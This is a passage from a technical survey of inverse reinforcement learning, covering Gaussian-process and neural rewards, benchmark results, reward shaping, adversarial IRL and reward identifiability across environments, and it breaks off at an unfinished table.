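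The algorithm spends the most time on K, which it must rebuild and invert at every training step. Inverting K for n inducing points takes time proportional to n³, so doubling n multiplies the time by eight. Levine and colleagues reduce this time by using only the states that the demonstrations visit, plus some random ones, as inducing points instead of every state. More complicated rewards need more points. Two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions, but a rapidly varying reward needs many.

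Learning the kernel generally makes the likelihood non-convex, so training can stop at a poor local optimum. This was a particular problem for a second kernel, which stretches part of each feature's range to represent sharp thresholds. Levine and colleagues needed several random restarts to find good solutions consistently.

The kernel also determines the reward predicted for unfamiliar states. When a new state is far from every inducing point in the relevant features, its covariances with those points are close to zero, and so is its predicted reward, regardless of how the expert would value the state. A Gaussian process can measure how uncertain such a prediction is. Levine and colleagues suggest using this uncertainty to train a cautious policy or to ask the expert for more demonstrations, but their algorithm uses only the mean prediction.

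### Backpropagating the difference in visits

Maximum entropy deep IRL (Wulfmeier et al.) uses a neural network for the reward. Its four-step training loop is the same as for a linear reward, except in how it computes the reward from the features and how it passes the error back to the weights.

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show the calculation. The unit computes a weighted sum of the features and replaces negative results with 0, and the reward is a multiple of its output:

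h(s) = max(0, v · φ(s))

r(s) = w h(s)

Let e(s) be the demonstrated visits to state s minus the expected visits. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule applied backwards through the layers, gives

gradient for w = Σ e(s) h(s)

gradient for v = Σ e(s) w φ(s), summed over the states where h(s) > 0

Without the hidden unit, the reward is w · φ(s) and the gradient is Σ e(s) φ(s), which equals the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. This is linear maximum entropy IRL, which is therefore a network with one layer and no constant term.

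The hidden layer makes the starting weights more important. A linear reward can start with all its weights at 0. If v and w both start at 0 in the small network, both gradients are 0 and the weights never change. Networks therefore usually start from random weights, and different random weights can lead to different rewards.

Wulfmeier and colleagues apply the same network to every cell of a map, so it can also compute rewards for a new map with the same features. The time this takes depends on the network's size, not on the number of demonstrations. A Gaussian process takes longer with more inducing points, which makes the network more attractive for a robot that keeps collecting data.

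### Objectworld and Binaryworld

Two artificial benchmarks supplied most of the early evidence about these methods. The older is Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects that Levine and colleagues introduced. The true reward is positive within 3 cells of one colour and 2 cells of another, negative within 3 cells of the first colour alone, and 0 elsewhere. The value of being near one colour therefore depends on whether the other is also nearby. All other colours are distractors.

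In Levine and colleagues' tests, each demonstration lasted 8 steps. With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian process consistently learned rewards whose policies performed as well as those for the true reward. Linear maximum entropy IRL improved with more data but remained worse.

A score on the training map is not enough to judge a learned reward. In another test by Levine and colleagues, on a simulated highway, the expert drove as fast as possible but slowed to at most twice the traffic's speed when a police vehicle was less than two car-lengths away. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than earlier methods on the training highway, but much better on new ones. The other methods had found rewards that worked on the training highway without depending on the right features.

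In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their network, which had two hidden layers, with the earlier methods on 32 × 32 Objectworld maps. The demonstrations followed the optimal policy but included 30% random actions. The researchers measured the expected value difference on the training map and on randomly generated transfer maps.

Linear maximum entropy IRL could not represent the reward well. The Gaussian process needed the fewest demonstrations, and the network matched its performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Results were similar whether the features were distances or binary indicators that an object was within a given distance. In Choi and Kim's own experiments, their conjunction method had performed about as well as the Gaussian process on this benchmark.

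Adding irrelevant colours did little harm to either the Gaussian process or the network, though the network overfitted slightly more. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the network's capacity to fit noise and suggest stronger regularisation. They left out the graphs for lack of space, so the size of the difference is unknown.

They designed Binaryworld to be harder. Each cell is randomly blue or red, and a state's nine features are the colours in the 3 × 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are blue, and 0 otherwise. No single cell predicts the reward well. If the rewards are +1 and −1 and all 512 colour patterns are equally common, the best weighted sum of the nine features explains only about 5% of the variance in the reward.

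The network learned this reward accurately on both the training and transfer maps, and clearly outperformed the other methods. The Gaussian process needed many more demonstrations, and the reward it learned was too smooth and was inaccurate for patterns missing from the demonstrations. These problems come from its kernel. A pattern with four blue cells differs in only one cell from some patterns with five, but in at least two from every other pattern with four. Under the kernel, some patterns with opposite rewards are therefore more similar than any two different patterns with the same positive reward. Adjusting the relevance of each feature doesn't help, because all nine cells are equally relevant.

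The conjunction method also did poorly. Wulfmeier and colleagues calculate that it would need 512 conjunctions, one for each pattern. A network can instead count the blue cells and reuse the count. If n is the number of blue cells, four hidden units are enough:

r = max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6)

This equals 1 when n is 4, −1 when n is 5, and 0 otherwise. A trained network may find a different solution, but any solution that uses the count will also work for patterns that don't appear in the demonstrations.

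In a further test on both benchmarks, the network learned without prepared features, using only the object or colour in each cell as input. Wulfmeier and colleagues used five layers, and the first two combined information from neighbouring cells with 3 × 3 filters. This larger network needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the network with prepared features. It could not have outperformed that network, because the prepared features were exactly those that defined the true reward.

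Both groups chose tests that suited their own methods. Levine and colleagues say that they designed their experiments to be hard for linear rewards, and that a linear method should do about as well as theirs when good features are known. Binaryworld is similarly hard for any method that relies on smoothness. The results show that the best family depends on the structure of the reward, but they do not show how often real tasks resemble either benchmark.

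### Sampling trajectories with guided cost learning

Maximum entropy deep IRL has to solve the decision process at every training step, which requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states. A robot arm pouring almonds into a cup meets neither requirement. The difficulty is computing the partition function Z, a sum over all possible trajectories.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from a sample of trajectories. They learn a cost c, so the probability of a trajectory τ is exp(−c(τ)) / Z. If a known distribution q has produced M trajectories, then

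Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)

Dividing by q corrects for trajectories that appear too often in the sample, but the estimate can still be poor if q rarely produces good trajectories. Suppose the only two routes through the yard have costs of 4 and 8, and q assigns probability 0.9 to the route with cost 8. If that route makes up nine of ten samples, the estimate equals the correct value, about 0.0187. But there is a 35% chance that all ten samples are of that route, which makes the estimate 50 times too small.

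Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampling distribution while it learns the cost:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the trajectories to the sample.
2. Update the cost network, lowering the cost of the demonstrations and raising the cost of the sampled trajectories, with most weight on those that contribute most to Z.
3. Improve the controller slightly for the new cost and repeat.

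As the controller improves, it produces more of the low-cost trajectories that dominate Z. Training also required adding the demonstrations to each small batch of samples. Otherwise the loss often became unbounded, because the network could lower the cost of the demonstrations indefinitely.

A flexible cost needs strong regularisation, since so many costs fit a few dozen demonstrations. Penalising large weights is often not enough, because different weights in a network can have very different effects on the cost. Finn and colleagues instead penalise the way the cost changes along a trajectory. If c_t is the cost of the state at time t, the two penalties are

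Σ [(c_{t+1} − c_t) − (c_t − c_{t−1})]²

Σ [max(0, c_t − c_{t−1} − 1)]²

The upper penalty discourages sudden changes in the slope of the cost. The lower penalty applies to demonstrations and penalises any rise in cost of more than 1 between consecutive steps. It suits tasks with a clear end point, where the expert usually makes steady progress towards the goal.

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. The tasks were placing a plate gently in a dish rack and pouring almonds from one cup into another. They compared the neural cost with an "affine" cost whose most complex terms are products of pairs of state variables. They also tried relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that doesn't adapt its samples. The table gives the success rates.

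| Task and cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: controller trained along with the cost | Guided cost learning: new controller trained on the finished cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dish rack, neural | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The pouring task is good evidence that some real tasks need a non-linear reward. But the learned cost was much less reusable than the 84.7% success rate suggests, because that figure comes from running the whole procedure, including cost learning, on each new position of the target cup. When the researchers kept the finished cost and trained only a new controller, success fell to 34%. They conclude that for complex motions the cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and note that a user can keep the controller and discard the cost. Keeping only the controller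 is enough for imitation but not for transfer. The researchers also tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels, but found that the demonstrations did not constrain it enough for this to work.

### Later comparisons of linear and neural rewards

Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, compared a linear reward with a neural network reward that had two hidden layers of 10 units each. They updated each reward after every observed action, using 150,000 state–action pairs per environment, and measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards. To limit the effect of poor starting weights, they ran 30 random starts in parallel and reported the reward with the highest likelihood. The linear reward generally reached its best accuracy sooner, but the neural reward was more accurate in the end.

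The network's advantage is unsurprising in Objectworld, one of the two environments. The other was a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own feature, so a linear reward could represent the true one exactly. The network's advantage there can't come from greater expressive power. It may reflect the training settings, since the researchers chose a learning rate 100 times larger for the network.

Li and Burdick (2017) varied the size of the network in *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a four-dimensional grid with 10,000 states and 200,000 demonstrations, larger networks recovered the reward more accurately, and extra width helped more than extra depth. This finding may not hold for networks that output the reward directly, because theirs outputs the sum of a state's reward and its discounted future value, and the reward is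 then calculated by subtraction. They also warn that a larger network may overfit the observed behaviour, a risk that would tend not to show up with such a large dataset.

### Very wide networks

Width also has a theoretical advantage. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, study a two-layer reward network with m hidden units:

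r(x) = (1/m) Σ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ · x)

The input x describes a state and an action. Each bⱼ is randomly set to 1 or −1 and stays fixed, while each θⱼ starts at random values and is then trained.

For a given input x, unit j is on if θⱼ · x is positive and off otherwise. When the width m is very large, training can change the reward substantially while barely moving any single unit's weights, so most units stay on or off as they were at the start. If none switched, the reward would be linear in θ. A very wide network is therefore almost a linear reward whose features come from its random starting weights. This makes the training objective nearly concave in θ, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and poor local optima disappear as the width grows.

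The analysis makes three main assumptions. First, under any policy, the agent's distribution over states settles quickly, whatever state it starts from. Second, the value network satisfies a regularity condition that ensures repeated updates converge to a single solution. Third, the inputs do not cluster near the boundaries where units switch on or off. The set of actions must also be finite.

Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm reaches a globally optimal reward, up to an error that depends on the width. Instead of solving the decision process at every step, the algorithm alternates one small update of the value network with one of the reward, using different step sizes so that the policy keeps up with the changing reward. Guaranteeing an error of ε requires a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁸, so halving the error could take 256 times as many steps,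 although the algorithm may perform much better in practice.

"Globally optimal" here means that no other weights make the demonstrations more likely. Zhang and colleagues add that, with enough demonstrations, the learned reward's expected log-likelihood is within ε of the true reward's, and they conclude that the algorithm can recover the true reward. But this bound does not limit the error in the reward itself. In the earlier choice between A and B, the likelihood was also concave, yet many different rewards maximised it.

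The result also assumes that the true reward is already known for some action. Knowing it can remove part of the ambiguity, as fixing B's reward at 0 did, but the likelihood may still be almost flat. For the expert who picks A 99% of the time, A's true reward is 4.60, yet rewards of 4 and 6 both give an average log-likelihood within 0.01 of the best.

The formula for the required number of demonstrations is not a practical guide either. The number it gives falls with the square of the network's width, and is less than one for 1,000 hidden units, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

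In experiments on four simulated walking and running robots, the algorithm learned from a single demonstration and reached 83% to 99.5% of the expert's score. The reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so they were deeper than the network in the proofs and far from infinitely wide. The experiments compared the algorithm with other imitation and IRL methods, but not with a linear reward. The scores measure how well the final policy performed the demonstrated task, so they are evidence of good imitation but not of an accurate or transferable reward.

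## What the reward may depend on: states, actions and shaping

The designer also chooses the reward function's inputs. The reward may depend on the state alone, r(s), on the state and the action, r(s, a), or on the next state as well, r(s, a, s′). With more inputs, the function can represent more rewards, but the learner can also encode facts about the dynamics in the reward, and these become wrong once the dynamics change.

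### Why shaping changes no decisions

Shaping starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. The shaped reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs. The potential of the second state, s₁, enters as γΦ(s₁) at step 0 and leaves as −γΦ(s₁) at step 1, and the same happens for every later state. After T steps only the two ends remain:

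shaped return = original return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is bounded and γ is less than 1, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The start state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that this holds whatever the dynamics are. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the result also covers tasks that end in an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves. Such a state can have a potential of 0.

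Suppose the gate in the yard has a potential of −3 and the dock a potential of 0. Whatever the potentials in between, shaping raises the return of the muddy route from −7.6 to −4.6 and that of the paved route from −3.44 to −0.44, so the gap between them is still 4.16.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, together with a partial converse. The converse, as restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that when nothing is known about the dynamics or the reward, the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies are shaping, multiplying the reward by a positive number, and adding a constant.

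Shaping also leaves the choice probabilities of the maximum entropy model unchanged, because it lowers the soft value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) characterises all the rewards that lead to a given policy in a given environment, and these rewards differ only by shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this result to continuous states and actions.

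With 16 states and 4 actions, a reward table has 64 entries. The expert's policy provides three independent probabilities per state, or 48 numbers. The other 16 unknowns are the potentials, which no number of demonstrations from that environment can determine.

### Two actions that swap their effects

The guarantee for all dynamics applies to the formula with the actual next state in it. A reward r(s, a) cannot see the next state, so it can only absorb the average potential of the states that the action leads to:

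r(s, a) + γ × (average of Φ over the next states) − Φ(s)

That average uses the old transition probabilities. Once they change, the stored numbers may no longer be a shaped version of the true reward.

Suppose a robot can move right to a bay where it receives a reward of 1, or left to a bay where it receives 0. The move itself gives no reward, and the trip ends after the bay. Let γ = 1, and give a potential of 1 to the start and the right bay, and 0 to the left bay and the end of the trip. The shaped reward is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for moving right, 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for moving left, and 0 in both bays. A learner that returns these shaped rewards has made no mistake that the demonstrations could reveal, because the robot still goes right and receives the original reward of 1.

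Now a mechanic crosses the wires of the steering motor, and the two actions swap their effects.

| Learned reward | Choice after the swap | True reward earned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 for right, −1 for left | right | 0 |
| 1 for the good bay, 0 for the other | left | 1 |

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example in which the agent returns to the start after each visit. After the swap, the misled agent loses 1 on every lap.

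### A discriminator with a reward inside

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to separate the reward from the potential during training. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. GAIL's discriminator can't be used as a reward after training, because once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything.

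AIRL gives the discriminator a special form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, g is the reward term and h is a learned potential. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its transitions.
2. Adjust g and h so that D is high on the expert's transitions and low on the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's transitions the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s).
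4. Improve the policy for this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

At the end, the designer keeps g and discards h.

Suppose the expert picks A 75% of the time and the learner currently picks each option half the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6 for A and 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33 for B. The learner's rewards are then ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for A and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for B, so it picks A more often. When it reaches 75%, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero for both options, so the learner stops changing. f is still informative at that point, because it equals the logarithm of the expert's choice probability.

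In longer tasks, that logarithm is the soft advantage Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how an action compares with the overall value of the state. Kang notes that econometricians obtain the same quantity directly from observed choice frequencies. The discriminator learns only this advantage, so whether AIRL recovers a reward depends on whether f divides into g and h in only one way.

### When the division is unique

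Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and every action has a single outcome. Then Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′), and a fully trained discriminator satisfies

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

One solution is g = r and h = V. To look for others, let Δ(s) = h(s) − V(s) be the error in the potential. Rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

for every possible move from s to s′. The left side does not depend on s′, so Δ must be equal in all the states that the agent can reach from s in one step. Call two such states linked. If chains of links connect all the states, Δ is the same everywhere, and g differs from the true reward only by a constant. Fu and colleagues call this property of the dynamics decomposability. Kang adds that every state must also be reachable in one step from some state, since otherwise nothing constrains h there.

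Decomposability can fail in ordinary-looking environments. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, a robot that must move to a neighbouring cell at every step alternates between black and white whatever it does, so adding 1 to the reward of every black cell doesn't change its decisions. If a later version of the robot can stand still, that extra reward could lead it to stay on a black cell. Allowing the robot to stand still during the demonstrations links the two colours and removes the ambiguity.

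Fu and colleagues prove three results about state-only rewards:

- If the true reward is state-only and the dynamics are decomposable, a learned state-only reward that gives the optimal policy in one environment gives it under all dynamics.
- A reward that gives the optimal policy under all dynamics must be state-only.
- If the transitions are also deterministic and training reaches its optimum, AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant.

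The middle result is too broad as worded, because it includes rewards that depend on the next state. The shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state and still gives the right policy under any dynamics. In the two-bay example, a reward computed from the bay that the robot actually enters would still give the right policy after the swap. A potential causes harm when the learner attaches it to an action whose effects later change.

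### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 in all others. AIRL recovered the true reward when it learned a state-only reward, but recovered a shaped advantage when it learned a state–action reward. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained a policy on each learned reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed as well as one trained on the true reward, while the policy trained on the state–action reward was only marginally better than acting at random.

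They also ran two transfer tests in simulated continuous control. In one, a point moves through a maze to a goal, and they then shift the wall to block the old route. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and they then shrink and disable its two front legs. The table gives mean scores over five runs (higher is better). GAN-GCL is an adversarial version of guided cost learning that classifies whole trajectories.

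| Method | Inputs to the reward | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIRL | state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | did not move forward |
| GAN-GCL | state | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL policy, reused | none | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows are the fairest comparison, because they differ mainly in the inputs to the reward. In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one, while the state–action reward encouraged the agent to follow the blocked route. On the ant, the state-only reward produced a new gait, a crawl on the two hind legs, but only 41% of the true reward's score. Removing the action did not help GAN-GCL, which had trouble learning even the original tasks.

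These results provide little evidence about non-linear rewards, because AIRL's reward term g was a linear function in the continuous-control tests and only the potential h was a neural network. A linear reward was enough for these tasks when a flexible potential could model the rest.

A state-only reward can also make imitation worse. In a test without transfer, AIRL learned to control a simulated running "half-cheetah" from 50 demonstrations. It scored 1,839.8 with a state–action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, compared with the expert's 1,811.2. On a swimming robot, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 139.1 and 136.4.

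As the policy improves, the discriminator is trained on fewer examples of early mistakes, and the reward may no longer penalise them. A new policy trained from scratch would then learn from a reward that is reliable only near the expert's behaviour, much as in the pouring task with guided cost learning. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds of training.

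### Random transitions and a disputed proof

The exact match that the theory relies on may be impossible when an action can have several outcomes. AIRL's f includes h(s′), which depends on the outcome, but the expert's choice probability doesn't. If the icy move described earlier sometimes ends in a puddle and sometimes at the dock, f has two different values for the same choice unless h is equal in both places.

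Suppose f matches the advantage on average instead. Kang shows that the equation for the error then becomes

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γ × (average of Δ over the next states)

for every action. All the actions in a state must now lead to the same average Δ, but the individual next states can have different values. The proof by Fu and colleagues moves from equal averages to equal values, and that step is valid only when each action has a single outcome.

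Their first theorem fails in a world with two states. Suppose every action, in either state, leads to each state with probability ½. The states are linked, so the dynamics are decomposable. But the actions have no effect, so every policy is optimal under every state-only reward, and the demonstrations contain no information about which state is better. A learner could therefore learn a reward that ranks the two states wrongly, and the error would show up under new dynamics in which the agent's actions affect the next state.

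In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) also found decomposability inadequate. They propose instead that P − I must have rank n − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the expert's actions, I is the identity matrix and n is the number of states. They argue that real environments will usually satisfy this condition.

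However, the two-state world also satisfies it, since P − I has rank 1 there. Averaging over actions removes the differences between actions, which are the only source of information about the reward. Kang's condition keeps those differences by requiring that only constant potentials have the same average after every action available in a state. Cao and colleagues also give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering action-independent rewards.

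Kang's condition helps explain why the small random test succeeded. With 16 states and 4 actions, the condition gives 48 equations in 16 potentials. If the transition probabilities are random, only constant potentials satisfy all the equations, barring a rare coincidence. In a real environment with a few weak actions, non-constant potentials may satisfy them too.

*Model-Based Reward Shaping for Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the mismatch in f with a learned model of the transitions, replacing h(s′) with its average over the model's predictions. The paper also bounds the error that an inaccurate model can cause. In simulated robot tasks, the method performed better than existing ones when the transitions were random, and about as well when they were deterministic.

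Kang points out that this allows an exact match but does not make the division between reward and potential unique. The method's reward term also takes the action as an input, which restores the full shaping ambiguity. Better performance in the training environment is therefore weak evidence that the reward would transfer.

### The choice of policy optimiser

AIRL can use any reinforcement learning algorithm in its fourth step, but the choice can affect the learned reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared two popular algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SAC adds a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, while the standard objective they used with PPO does not. SAC imitated the expert faster and more accurately, but the rewards learned with it transferred poorly.

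Their best results came from learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC. They tested this combination on three changes of maze and on ants with disabled or lengthened legs. In all five tests, the new policy performed close to one trained on the true reward. Rewards saved at six points late in training also transferred well, so the result did not depend on choosing a particular checkpoint.

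The paper's explanation is less convincing than its experiments. It proves that a reward learned with SAC contains an extra term that depends on the expert's action probabilities in the old environment. But the proof assumes that the expert maximises reward alone while the learner maximises reward plus entropy. If the expert also follows the maximum entropy model, the same term appears on both sides and cancels. The theorem therefore describes a mismatch between expert and learner, not a general fault of SAC. The experiments are still a reason not to choose a reward by how well its policy imitates the expert.

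### Rewards that depend on the action

All the guarantees for AIRL assume that the true reward depends only on the state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, argues that this is rarely true in economics, where the action itself usually has a cost or benefit. For example, a shopper pays for a purchase, and a firm pays to replace a machine. Robots also use energy when they move.

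A state-only reward can also fail in the two-bay example. Suppose both bays are worth 0, but steering left gives a reward of −1 because of a worn motor. The expert goes right, as before. A state-only learner can fit this behaviour only by giving the right-hand bay a higher reward, so after the wires are crossed, it steers left to reach that bay and receives −1. The action reward of 0 for right and −1 for left is now the true one, and a learner that uses it correctly steers right.

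The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so no algorithm could determine from them which reward will transfer. The choice between state-only and state–action rewards is an assumption about the expert, and the designer has to justify it with knowledge from outside the data.

Adding the action to AIRL's reward term g does not solve the problem. For any potential h, there is then a g that makes f match the expert perfectly, so the division of f into g and h becomes arbitrary.

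### Fixing a normalisation

Econometricians let the reward depend on actions and usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action, whose reward they already know in every state. In a model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. In medicine, it might be giving no treatment. Kang proves that the anchor action's reward determines the rest of the reward function, given the expert's policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. The proof allows random transitions and does not require decomposability.

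*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this idea in a method called GenPQR. The designer chooses a distribution μ over the actions in each state and specifies the average reward c(s) under it:

Σ μ(a | s) r(s, a) = c(s), summed over the actions

An anchor action is the special case in which μ puts all its weight on one action. The designer could also fix the average reward of all actions, or estimate c(s) from separate data on outcomes.

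The method begins with a reward that requires almost no work. Setting r(s, a) = log π(a | s), where π is now the expert's policy, reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly, because the soft value of every state is then zero. Every other reward that fits is a shaped version of this one, and the normalisation selects one of them:

1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action in each state, which gives an estimate of π(a | s).
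2. Use repeated regressions to find the function Q that satisfies Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − c(s) + γ × (average of Q̄ over the next states), where Q̄(s) is the average of Q(s, a) under μ.
3. Compute the reward as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) + c(s).

GenPQR's result depends on whether the normalisation is correct. In the earlier example, the bays are worth 1 and 0 and moving earns 0. With γ = 1, a maximum entropy expert goes right 73% of the time. Suppose the designer assigns a reward of 0 to going left and to stopping in either bay. GenPQR then returns ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1 for right and 0 for left, and this reward fails after the swap, as the shaped reward did. If the designer instead knows that stopping earns 1 in the good bay and 0 in the other, GenPQR returns 0 for both moves, and the reward still works after the swap.

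Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit the behaviour the model can represent. This is true within one environment, but a false anchor can produce the wrong policy in another. The GenPQR paper proves that any reward consistent with the expert, even log π(a | s), gives the correct difference in value between two policies as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. The exact reward matters when either of these changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward.

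### How accurate GenPQR is

The paper bounds the average error in the reward by

√C × [error in Q + (1 + γ√K / (1 − γ)) × error in log π]

C is the largest ratio between μ's probability for an action and the expert's. K is C multiplied by two measures of how well the demonstrations cover the relevant states, each at least 1. If the expert takes the anchor action only 5% of the time, C = 20. With γ = 0.9 and perfect coverage of states, the bound then multiplies the error in log π by about 184. This is a worst case, but it shows why the anchor should be an action the expert takes often. Under standard conditions, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n recorded transitions, and more slowly in practice if the expert almost never takes some actions.

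The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on a single anchor action. Both used the same AIRL estimate of the expert's policy. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated reward and its correlation with the true reward, averaged over 100 runs.

| Demonstrations | Share of anchor actions | DeepPQR: error | DeepPQR: correlation | GenPQR: error | GenPQR: correlation |
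| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when anchor actions are scarce, because its regressions use transitions from every action. With 40 actions to choose from, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

Another test with 20 actions used a separate, additional dataset of states and outcomes, without the actions taken. Using 5,000 of these extra trajectories to estimate c(s) gave an error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. With only 100 extra trajectories, the two versions were about equally accurate.

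These experiments measure reward accuracy directly, which most of the AIRL experiments do not. But the environment was artificial, its transitions were deterministic, and the anchor action's reward was exactly 0, as the methods assumed. The experiments do not show how much a small error in the assumed anchor reward would matter, or how well the learned reward would work under new dynamics.

### From a normalised reward to a new policy

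Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to turn a normalised reward into a policy for new dynamics. They solve the equations for the old and new environments together, which cancels the main effect of any error in the fitted reward. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities remain. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward first and then plan with it as if it were exact, but this carries the reward error straight into the plan.

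They tested both approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using no treatment as the anchor. The data were 2,500 expert episodes from the old environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one. Solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the new state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss from following the learned policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the better estimates changed few decisions that mattered, at least in this simulator. The analysis assumes the normalisation is correct, so it does not protect against a false anchor.

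*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops statistical theory for estimating a policy's value under a normalised reward, including under a different discount factor.

A designer who has no trustworthy anchor and doubts that the reward is state-only can instead collect more varied demonstrations. Cao and colleagues prove that the same expert's behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose the environments.

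## Demonstrations from several environments

One environment leaves the shaping potential undetermined, so every reward that fits a maximum entropy expert there has the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the next states)

where π is the expert's policy and V, the expert's soft value function, can be any function of the state. A second environment helps because the average over next states changes with the dynamics, while the reward stays the same.

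### One reward, two unknown value functions

Suppose experts with the same reward give demonstrations in two environments. Each environment has its own policy and its own unknown value function, and both must give the same reward for every state and action:

log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ × (average of V₁ in environment 1) = log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ × (average of V₂ in environment 2)

If the learner knows the policies and dynamics, these are linear equations in V₁ and V₂. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. The equations still hold if the same constant is added to V₁ and V₂, so at best the solution is unique up to that constant. In that case, the reward is also known up to a constant.

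Cao and colleagues stated this requirement in a form that is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restates it as a condition on the rank of a matrix. For each action a, the matrix has a block of rows [I − γP₁ₐ, −(I − γP₂ₐ)], where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the transition matrices of the two environments. The experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

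Suppose a robot works in a left bay and a right bay. Button 1 keeps it where it is, and button 2 moves it to the other bay. In a second workshop a mechanic has crossed the wires, so the buttons swap their effects. Let γ = 0.9 and fix the value of the left bay at 0 in both workshops, which sets constants aside. Raising the value of the right bay by x in the normal workshop, or by y in the crossed one, changes the reward as follows:

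| Bay and button | Normal workshop | Crossed workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
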